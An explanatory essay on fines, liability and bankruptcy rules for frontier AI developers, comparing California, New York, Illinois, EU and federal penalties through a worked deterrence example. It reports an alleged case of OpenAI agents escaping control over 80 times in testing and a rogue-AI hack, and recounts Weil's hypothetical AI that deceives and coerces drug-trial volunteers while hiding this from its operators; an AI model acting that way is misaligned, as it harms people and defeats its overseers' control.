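The main AI safety laws set maximum fines rather than charging developers for each unit of risk they create. American states cap the fine for each violation at a fixed sum, while the European Union caps it at a share of the company's annual revenue. For the developer in the worked example, one violation could cost up to $1 million in California and up to $1.5 billion in the EU.

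### Who pays, for what, and how much

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer can be fined for missing documents, false or misleading statements, unreported safety incidents, or failure to follow its own published framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act penalises the same four breaches. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, sets the same maximums. The text that passed the state Senate adds a fifth breach, failing to commission a yearly independent audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

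The EU's AI Act has two sets of fines. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines under it since 2 August 2026. Article 99 covers companies that make, sell or use AI systems more generally. Its top rate of 7% of turnover applies to banned practices such as social scoring, but not to skipping a safety test.

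S. 2938, one of several bills on frontier AI before Congress, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme and forbid them to release a model unless they do. It would set a minimum fine rather than a maximum. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

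The table also includes SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, because it based fines on the cost of training the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

| Law or bill | Status | Who pays | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
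| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California, plus missing audits | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Breaching model duties; withholding information or access; ignoring the Commission's demands | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
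| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Applies in stages since August 2025 | Companies that make, sell or use AI systems | Banned practices; other breaches; misleading the authorities | Up to 7%, 3% or 1% of worldwide turnover, with fixed alternatives of €35 million, €15 million and €7.5 million |
| S. 2938 (federal) | Introduced September 2025 | Developers of the largest models | Staying out of the testing programme, or releasing a model without it | At least $1 million a day |
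| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of the most expensive models | Breaches that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of computing power for training |

All three state laws place some duties on smaller frontier developers but fine only the large ones. In California, a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking either rule. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies but acknowledged in the law that these companies' models might become dangerous later. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change the law's definitions.

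A developer that omits a safeguard violates the duty to follow its own framework only if the framework promised that safeguard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, requiring companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and communicate honestly about it. They can also rewrite the plan, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If breaking a promise cost $800 million instead of $1 million, developers would promise less or word their promises more vaguely. Large fines therefore work better for duties that a legislature or regulator has defined.

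### What counts as one violation

None of the three state laws defines what counts as a single violation, so a court would have to decide. If a court accepted the Midas Project's accusation about missing risk tiers and counted each of OpenAI's three releases as one violation, the maximum under California's law would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier, four per model, the maximum for the twelve violations would be $12 million. Under the New York and Illinois rules, the same two counts would give maximums of $7 million and $34 million, assuming that the higher maximum for later violations applies to every violation after the first. The clauses don't make clear whether a court must have penalised the first violation before that happens.

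White Castle faced a $17 billion claim over fingerprint scans because the law didn't define what counts as one violation. A claim of that size is unlikely under the AI safety laws and bills because the breaches mostly concern a few documents and incidents rather than millions of users. A court would need to find 800 violations in California, or 268 in New York, to reach the $800 million that would deter the developer in the worked example.

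One advantage of counting breaches separately is that lying about a breach can raise the maximum fine. A developer that skips a promised safeguard and then lies about it has committed two violations, so it can be fined up to $2 million instead of $1 million.

### The maximums on the worked example

The developer saves $200 million a year by leaving out a safeguard, and a regulator has a 25% chance of detecting the omission. The next table assumes that the omission breaks the law in question and counts as one violation, that courts always impose the sum shown, and that the model cost $1 billion to train.

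| Basis of the fine | Fine | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | $0.25 million |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $0.75 million |
| 10% of training cost (SB 1047, first violation) | $100 million | $25 million |
| 30% of training cost (SB 1047, later violation) | $300 million | $75 million |
| $1 million a day for a year (S. 2938) | $365 million | $91 million |
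| 3% of turnover (EU) | $1.5 billion | $375 million |

Only the EU's fine costs more than the developer saves. It would still deter if the detection probability fell to 14%, but not if it fell to 13%. The smallest fine, $1 million, is about ten minutes' revenue for this developer.

Small fines can still enforce duties that are cheap to perform and easy to check. If a regulator has a 90% chance of noticing a missing safety framework, a $1 million fine deters any developer that would save less than $900,000 by not publishing one. Writing down existing procedures may well cost less than that.

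Incident reporting requirements are harder to enforce. If outsiders have a 25% chance of discovering an incident anyway, a $1 million fine gives a developer a financial reason to report it only if the publicity would cost less than about $333,000. A $3 million fine raises that limit to $1 million. Most incidents that a frontier developer would want to hide would probably cost it more than that in lost business if they became public.

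### How the state maximums fell

New York's legislature originally chose much larger fines. The first version of the RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for much lower penalties before signing the law, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the resulting stakes "modest". The amendment cut both maximums by 90% before the law took effect. It also brought New York closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

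SB 53 originally set a maximum fine of $10 million, which an amendment lowered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another amendment limited several categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm, which helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack.

The earlier, higher fines would also have failed to deter the violation in the worked example. The expected cost of a $10 million fine is $2.5 million, and that of a $30 million fine is $7.5 million, while the developer saves $200 million. The cuts matter more for incident reports. With a $10 million fine, a developer would report an incident if disclosing it cost up to about $3.3 million in lost business, ten times the limit under the present fine.

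New York probably lost more by dropping the injunction. The amended clause provides only for monetary penalties. The attorney general might still get a court order under an older state law against persistent illegality in business, but would first have to persuade a court that the law applied.

A low maximum fine mainly benefits developers that break the rules deliberately, though there is a case for starting with small fines. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Honest companies will misread some duties that are new and vague, and a huge fine for an honest mistake would encourage wasteful caution. But courts can already fine these companies much less than the maximum, because the amount depends on severity, and statements made reasonably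 and in good faith do not count as violations.

### Daily fines and training costs

A daily fine gives a violator a reason to stop. The developer in the example saves about $548,000 for each day without the safeguard, so a fine of $1 million a day is enough to end the breach once a regulator has found it. To deter the breach from the start, the fine would have to be about $2.2 million a day, because the developer expects to be fined for only a quarter of its violations. S. 2938 would allow a fine that high because it sets no upper limit.

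Daily fines also need a violation with a clear start and end. A missing safeguard has both, at least if the company keeps good records. A false statement takes a moment to make but may mislead the public for months, so legislators would need to decide whether the fine accumulates until the company corrects the statement.

Fines tied to training cost grow with the size of the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the two Californian bills, gives SB 1047's maximum fines as 10% of computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 1047 valued computing power at market prices, so a company that owned its chips could not claim that training had cost it little. In the worked example, training would have to cost $8 billion for the 10% fine to deter, or about $2.7 billion for the 30% fine.

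A fine based on training cost works on a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. However, better methods let developers train equally capable models for less money each year, so the maximum fine for releasing an equally dangerous model would shrink. Developers also use some of the computing power to train models to be safer, which would raise the fine.

### Fines based on turnover

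Turnover is easier to establish than harm or gain. Large companies publish audited accounts, and a regulator can calculate 3% of turnover without an expert on catastrophic risk. A fine of 3% of annual turnover also equals about 11 days' turnover for a company of any size, whereas a fixed fine becomes trivial as the company grows.

Revenue also tracks part of what a developer gains from a breach. A developer that skips a test to release a model before its competitors benefits mostly through sales, and a company with more customers usually has more sales to gain.

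But revenue measures neither the harm nor the rest of the gain. Suppose two developers each save $200 million by skipping a safeguard, and each omission adds $500 million to expected harm. One developer sells only AI and has revenue of $5 billion, while the other earns $400 billion, mostly from advertising. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected cost of a 3% fine is $37.5 million for the first and $3 billion for the second. The first still profits from the breach, but the second faces an expected fine 15 times what it saved, which gives it a strong reason to be overcautious.

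The EU could fine a laboratory with no revenue only up to its fixed maximum of €15 million, however dangerous the laboratory's model. In the three American states, the laboratory would pay nothing unless its affiliates' revenue brought the group above $500 million. Fines can also be small relative to the current revenue of a fast-growing company, because the EU uses the previous year's turnover. If a company's revenue triples in a year, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's.

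These objections are weaker if turnover sets only the maximum fine, as it does in the EU, than if the law uses turnover to calculate the fine itself. A maximum doesn't need to measure harm as long as it is high enough for the regulator to impose the right fine. The regulator can base that fine on how much the company saved by breaking the law and the chance of detection. To cover companies with little revenue, legislators could set the maximum at 3% of turnover or 30% of training cost, whichever is higher. A laboratory with no sales that spent $3 billion on training would then face a fine of up to $900 million.

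Penalties under Anthropic's June 2026 framework could also rise with global revenue. To deter the developer in the worked example, the penalty would have to be 1.6% of revenue if the probability of detection were 25%, and 8% if it were 5%. The proposal would cost Anthropic more than current state laws do, but it would cost some of its rivals even more. Google, for example, would pay a percentage of its global revenue, including advertising, for a breach by its AI division.

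### Typical fines and orders to stop

Courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum fines that the comparison has assumed so far. The EU's data protection law has allowed fines of up to 4% of turnover since 2018. The Irish regulator's €1.2 billion fine against Meta under that law in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1% of Meta's revenue. A 1% fine would cost the developer in the worked example $500 million, or an expected $125 million at a 25% detection probability, so skipping the safeguard would still save it money. Viscusi found that American workplace regulators have also set low fines, even after deaths.

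An order to stop selling a model can cost far more than a fine. One week off the market would cost the developer in the worked example nearly $1 billion in revenue. Not all of that revenue is profit, and some customers would wait, but others would move to a competitor and stay there. A narrower order could hold back one new model until the safeguard was in place, which would remove any head start the developer hoped to gain by skipping it.

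The EU has an advantage here because the Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of turnover for refusing. The release bans in Anthropic's framework would work similarly. SB 53 gives the attorney general no such power over models, though it lets courts issue orders to protect whistleblowers.

An order that takes a model out of use is harder to undo than a fine. If a court later finds that a fine was a mistake, the state can refund it, but customers who relied on the model cannot recover the weeks they went without it. A judge who knows this may hesitate to issue an order, especially if the breach is a missing document. The threat of an order is therefore probably most credible for a model that the developer has not yet released, because nobody depends on it.

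### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, over the missing risk tiers. Neither accusation is known to have led to a fine.

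The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken more visible action over the Hugging Face hack. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His November complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

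In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. This is close to the breach in the worked example, but SB 53 does not directly require any particular safeguard. Bonta is instead using the unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the maximum for 80 losses of control would be $200,000, which is less than SB 53 allows for a single breach.

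The total could be far larger if the court counts misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian users and counted each user as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. California's general consumer law could therefore produce a larger fine than its AI safety law, but only if the court treated a dangerous experiment as deceiving customers.

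The dispute over the subpoenas also shows why the EU has a separate fine for withholding information. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, even if it never proves another breach. Without this fine, a developer with something serious to hide would have good reason to say as little as possible.

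In California, some of those involved now want a stronger law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that SB 53, the narrower of the two, did not cover the hack. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

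From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement must name the company's main owners and three contacts, and the company must pay a share of a new office's running costs within the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois Senate's text contains a similar requirement.

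The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That may be enough, because the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a missing name will be obvious. A company that doesn't pay its share of the costs will owe that share on top of the fine.

The steady funding may be more useful than the fine, because staff who read the documents and question the companies would raise the chance of detecting other breaches. But even if the office caught every violation, a maximum fine of $3 million would not deter a developer that saves $200 million by breaking the law.

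## When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Liability for the harm itself can cost a developer far more than $3 million. If a model causes a $500 billion catastrophe and a court holds the developer responsible, the developer owes the full amount unless a statute caps it. But the developer in the worked example can pay at most $100 billion. The other $400 billion falls on the victims, or on taxpayers who help them, so the developer has no financial reason to take it into account.

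### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone who owns $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one. What a company expects to pay is therefore

chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and its assets.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for a catastrophe however careful it was, but it can pay no more than the $100 billion it has. The safeguard lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so it saves the developer an expected 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year. The safeguard costs $200 million, so the developer leaves it out, even though it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. Punitive damages can't help, because the developer would already lose everything it has in a catastrophe.

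A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so buying the safeguard removes all of its liability risk instead of half. In the example, this saves 0.2% × $100 billion = $200 million a year, which equals the cost of the safeguard. The table shows how much the safeguard is worth to developers with different amounts to lose.

| The most the developer can pay | Yearly value of the safeguard to it under strict liability | Yearly value under negligence |
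|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

A developer has a reason to buy the safeguard only if it has more than $200 billion to lose under strict liability, or more than $100 billion under negligence. The lower figure for negligence assumes that courts know the safeguard is part of reasonable care, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. It also assumes that a careless developer pays for every catastrophe, including the half in the example that would have happened even with the safeguard. If courts could tell which ones those were, and excused the developer for them, negligence would deter no better than strict liability.

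Shavell also showed that judgment-proof companies take on too many risky activities. In his example, an electricity company builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only $100 million. An AI developer that buys the safeguard still causes $500 million of expected harm a year, but under strict liability it expects to pay only $100 million of that. If the whole risk comes from one model that earns $300 million a year, the developer will keep the model running, even though the expected harm exceeds the profit. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has even less reason to stop.

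Liability that is too weak to deter on its own still reduces the fine a regulator needs. If strict liability makes the safeguard worth $100 million a year to the developer, a fine has to provide only the other $100 million of incentive. The smallest fine that deters then falls from $800 million to $400 million.

Legislators could instead bar any company that can't pay for the worst harm it might cause. Shavell objected that this would exclude companies that can easily afford the expected harm. A developer with $50 billion of revenue could pay for an expected harm of $500 million a year, but it couldn't set aside $500 billion for the worst case. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) compares such rules with compulsory insurance, which requires only that a company can pay the premium.

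### Preventing disasters and limiting them

In Shavell's 1986 model, spending on care does not reduce the assets that victims can claim. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that if a company goes bankrupt, any money it had not spent on safety would go to its creditors. The creditors therefore bear part of the cost of its precautions, which makes care cheaper for the company and could even lead it to take too much. A company with a 50% chance of a ruinous accident can expect to bear only half the cost of its precautions.

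*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that this effect does little to offset the judgment-proof problem when disasters are rare. The discount for the developer in the example is 0.1% of $200 million, or $200,000.

The kind of precaution matters more. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) distinguishes care that makes an accident less likely from care that limits the damage. Navigation equipment makes a shipwreck less likely, while lifeboats save people once the ship is sinking. Similarly, an AI developer can test a model before release to make an accident less likely, and build a system for quickly shutting down every copy to limit the damage.

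Suppose a developer that can pay $100 billion faces a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. A shutdown system that reduced the damage to $150 billion would prevent $350 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the developer would gain nothing from this system because it would lose its $100 billion either way. A better system that reduced the damage to $50 billion would leave the developer solvent and cut its expected payments from $100 million to $50 million a year. The developer would therefore pay at most $50 million a year for a system that prevents $450 million of expected harm a year.

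Companies therefore tend to take either the right amount of this kind of care, and stay solvent, or none at all, as Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show. A shipowner that carries no lifeboats may even spend too much on navigation, because each wreck costs it more than it would with them.

A negligence rule helps here too. If courts treated a shutdown system as part of reasonable care, a developer that installed one would owe nothing after a catastrophe, so either system would be worth $100 million a year to it. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest conclude that negligence is the best of the remedies they compare, whichever kind of care is involved.

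### Which AI developers could pay

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not pay that much.

OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Both were losing money, and their main assets were algorithms and skilled staff, which are difficult to sell. They would probably have had to ask investors for the $20 billion, and investors might have refused after a disaster. Elon Musk's xAI seemed more likely to be able to pay because it had a very rich backer and a huge supercomputer, though Trout could not tell whether it owned the supercomputer's chips.

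Trout put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. By July 2026 the two together were taking in about $100 billion a year, according to a count by the writer Benjamin Todd. Their average revenue was then about the same as that of the developer in the worked example. Revenue isn't profit, but either company could now probably raise $20 billion unless the accident had destroyed its business.

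A catastrophe could cost much more than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The richest technology companies might be able to pay for damage on the scale of Katrina's, but no company could pay for a pandemic.

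Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million are the least able to pay damages, and the three state laws do not fine them, so even one with a dangerous model may have little to fear.

Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem, but he concluded that competition and overconfidence probably matter more. He doesn't think Musk or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but the arithmetic supports it. If a safeguard reduces the annual risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, putting an extra $20 billion at stake makes the safeguard worth only $20 million a year more, about three and a half hours' revenue for the developer in the example.

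### Market value and debt

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but victims of a catastrophe it caused could not have collected that much. A company's market value reflects the profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe would quickly lower those expectations. Customers might leave, and a court might order the company to withdraw its models. Staff could leave too, since California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The assets left for creditors would be chips, buildings and perhaps the model that caused the disaster.

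Market value does more to deter harm than to compensate victims, because shareholders lose it whether or not the victims receive anything. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $300 billion, a safeguard that cuts the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $300 million a year to its shareholders, and they should want to buy it for $200 million. So the basic model probably understates how much a highly valued developer has to lose. But this helps only if executives take a one-in-a-thousand risk seriously, and a developer running out of money has little value left to protect.

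Debt reduces both compensation and deterrence. Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that lenders who have taken a company's assets as security are paid before accident victims, who share what remains with other creditors. Suppose the developer's assets would fetch $100 billion, but it has borrowed $60 billion against its chips and data centres. After a $500 billion catastrophe, the victims would get at most $40 billion, or 8 cents for each dollar of harm. The shareholders would have only $40 billion to lose, so the safeguard would be worth $40 million a year to them instead of $100 million.

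A company that fears large damages therefore has a reason to borrow more. Some legal scholars propose removing this incentive by paying victims before secured lenders. Lenders would then charge risky developers more, or refuse to lend until they saw evidence of proper safeguards.

### Subsidiaries and small companies

Limited liability means that shareholders normally lose no more than they invested in a company, even when the shareholder is another company. Alphabet could afford a $20 billion judgment, but if a subsidiary with few assets ran the model that did the damage, the victims might be unable to collect from Alphabet. Courts can make a parent company pay, but only in limited circumstances.

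A Supreme Court case about pollution shows how much this protection can matter. Before *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), some federal appeals courts made a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site if the parent could have controlled the subsidiary. The Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had run the site themselves. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared factories in regions where the ruling changed the law with factories in regions where courts already followed a narrow rule.

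Over the next five years, factories in the first group released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the others. They made 15–17% fewer improvements to their production processes to prevent pollution, and they didn't produce more goods. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as Shavell's theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

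A large company can also pass dangerous work to an independent small one. In 1973, for example, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged chemicals into a river. Alberini and Austin (1999) report in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that the federal Environmental Protection Agency fined the small company $3.8 million. By then the company was worth $32, so it never paid.

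The best-known evidence that this is widespread comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied dangers such as workplace carcinogens, which can cause disease decades after exposure, giving a company plenty of time to move the work elsewhere before anyone sues. They used a regression on the number of small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability was expanding, and found that entry had risen more in hazardous industries than general trends would explain. But Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the study did not show how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones, so some may have had nothing to do with avoiding liability.

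Later evidence is mixed. Alberini and Austin examined chemical spills from 1987 to 1995, when many states were adopting strict liability for toxic sites. In states with strict liability, injuries from spills rose with the number of small factories but not large ones. In states that still used negligence, injuries rose with the number of large factories. This fits the idea that strict liability pushes dangerous work into small firms.

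However, the abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so existing small firms may have specialised in riskier work. Strict liability still made spills less frequent and less severe overall, once the analysis accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it.

Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less of their crude oil shipping after the 1989 oil spill in Alaska from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, although Shell announced after the spill that it would hire independent contractors. Brooks explains the decline by arguing that a contractor close to insolvency takes too little care, and the resulting accidents can create more liability than the oil company avoids by hiring it.

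AI developers have a similar reason to keep dangerous work away from careless contractors, and they would be reluctant to hand over their best models. Subsidiaries are a more serious worry, because a parent can decide how carefully its subsidiary works while keeping most of the group's assets out of reach of claims against the subsidiary. The state laws count affiliates' revenue when deciding whom to fine, but that does not by itself make the affiliates liable to victims.

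Owners can also close a company before the harm appears. Hansmann and Kraakman report that shareholders commonly remain liable for only three to five years after a company dissolves, and only up to the amount they received from it. If other people had copied a dangerous model, the copies could still do damage after that period.

Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders pay whatever the company can't, in proportion to their shares. In the worked example, an investor with 1% of the developer would owe $4 billion of the unpaid $400 billion. This would give investors a strong reason to ask about safety before buying shares, but collecting from thousands of them would be slow and expensive. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* would instead make whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act pay. That would usually take only one lawsuit, but few people who control a frontier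 developer could pay $400 billion either.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI's recent bankruptcy shows on a small scale how quickly an AI company's value can disappear. Investors once valued the company, which let people create and talk to chatbot characters, at over $1 billion. Several families sued it over the deaths of children who had used the service, and some also sued Google. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of these cases on undisclosed terms. Any claimant still unpaid by the autumn had to compete with Character.AI's other creditors.

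Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company blamed high development costs, not the lawsuits, and had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Two years earlier, Google had agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology. But AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company's court filings estimated its assets at only $50 million to $100 million, and its liabilities in the same range.

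Disney set a minimum price for the auction by offering $20 million for some of Character.AI's intellectual property. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The winning bid is about 3% of $1 billion, and little more than twice the value of one statistical life.

If the $32 million were all the money available and every creditor ranked equally, creditors would get 32 to 64 cents for each dollar owed. Lawyers' fees and any secured loans would reduce that for people with injury claims, while insurance or other assets could increase it. Families who also have a claim against Google are in a much better position, because Google can pay in full.

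The sale also created a conflict between creditors and users. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), Character.AI's assets included its models, its training data and users' private conversations. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case, and Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew whether the company had been entitled to collect the data.

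Character.AI says the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of users under 18. Withholding this data protects those users, but it may also lower the sale price and leave less money for people the company has harmed.

### Where fines rank

Fines come near the end of the queue in an American bankruptcy. When a company closes and a trustee sells its assets, the Bankruptcy Code sets roughly this order of payment:

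1. secured lenders, from the assets pledged to them;
2. the costs of the bankruptcy, and some wages and taxes;
3. other creditors, including suppliers, unsecured lenders and victims owed compensation;
4. fines and punitive damages that do not compensate for an actual loss;
5. shareholders.

The order in which creditors are paid is less rigid if the company reorganises and stays in business, but creditors who object to the reorganisation plan must still get at least as much as they would if the company closed. A regulator can usually continue a lawsuit over a safety breach during the bankruptcy, but it can't collect a fine ahead of other creditors.

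This order makes sense for compensation, since the state does not take money that victims need. But a bankrupt company may pay very little of a fine. Alberini and Austin describe a landfill in Virginia that was fined $1.5 million after fish began dying nearby in 1989. Its owner filed for bankruptcy and paid only $100,000.

A regulator can avoid this problem by fining a company for the breach while the company is still solvent. In the worked example, a fine works if the developer can pay just over $800 million, but strict liability works only if it has more than $200 billion to lose.

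## Penalising risk before the harm occurs

A fine for breaking a safety rule deters even a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But someone has to write the rule first, and nobody is sure what it should require for the newest AI models. Some lawyers and economists have therefore proposed charging developers for the risk they create, whether or not they broke a rule.

### Liability or regulation

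Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities: making people pay for the accidents they cause, and regulating their conduct in advance. He thought the choice depended on four things:

- whether regulators or companies know more about the risk;
- whether a company could pay for the harm;
- whether anyone would sue it; and
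- how much each system costs to run.

For AI, these considerations conflict. Developers understand their models better than officials do, which favours liability. Liability is also cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must also check companies that would never have caused one. But no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes, and few victims of diffuse harm would sue, so liability alone gives developers too little reason to take care. Shavell thought similar problems justified the heavy regulation of serious health and environmental hazards.

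Regulation also works with a much smaller penalty than one that applies only after a catastrophe. In the worked example, the smallest fine that deters is $800 million, or 0.16% of the $500 billion harm, because the developer has a 25% chance of paying it each year. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.2%, so a penalty imposed only then would have to exceed $100 billion to have the same effect.

A legislature can use both safety rules and liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that when regulators lack perfect information and companies may escape paying for harm, neither tool is always better and using both usually helps. Suppose a rule requires every developer to buy the $200 million safeguard, but one developer knows that its model is unusually dangerous and that another $50 million a year of monitoring would cut the chance of catastrophe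 by a further 0.1 percentage points. The regulator doesn't know this, so no rule requires the monitoring. Under strict liability, a developer with $100 billion to lose would still buy it, because it would cut expected losses by $100 million a year, even though liability was too weak to make the developer buy the original safeguard.

### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks liability should be the main way to govern AI. Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so in his view no regulator can write rules that would ensure it. Developers that expect to pay for the risks they create have a reason to look for better safeguards, including ones no official has thought of. His two main proposals are strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems and punitive damages after a near miss that charge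 the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

Weil wants strict liability because victims in a negligence case must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Courts rarely ask whether a careful driver needed to make the trip, and he expects them to be as reluctant to call releasing a model negligent. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees because a Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason to treat a dangerous model differently. If he is right, victims need strict liability less than Weil thinks. The punitive damages matter more than the choice between strict liability and negligence, since neither rule can make a developer pay more than it has.

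Weil gives the example of an AI system that can't find enough volunteers to test a risky drug. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The system's behaviour suggests that it could have done something much worse, and the jury finds that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

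A second essay, Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for the punitive damages one victim should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for the developer to pay for.
- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for.
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster.
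- EA is the average of that measure over all the harms the developer could pay for.

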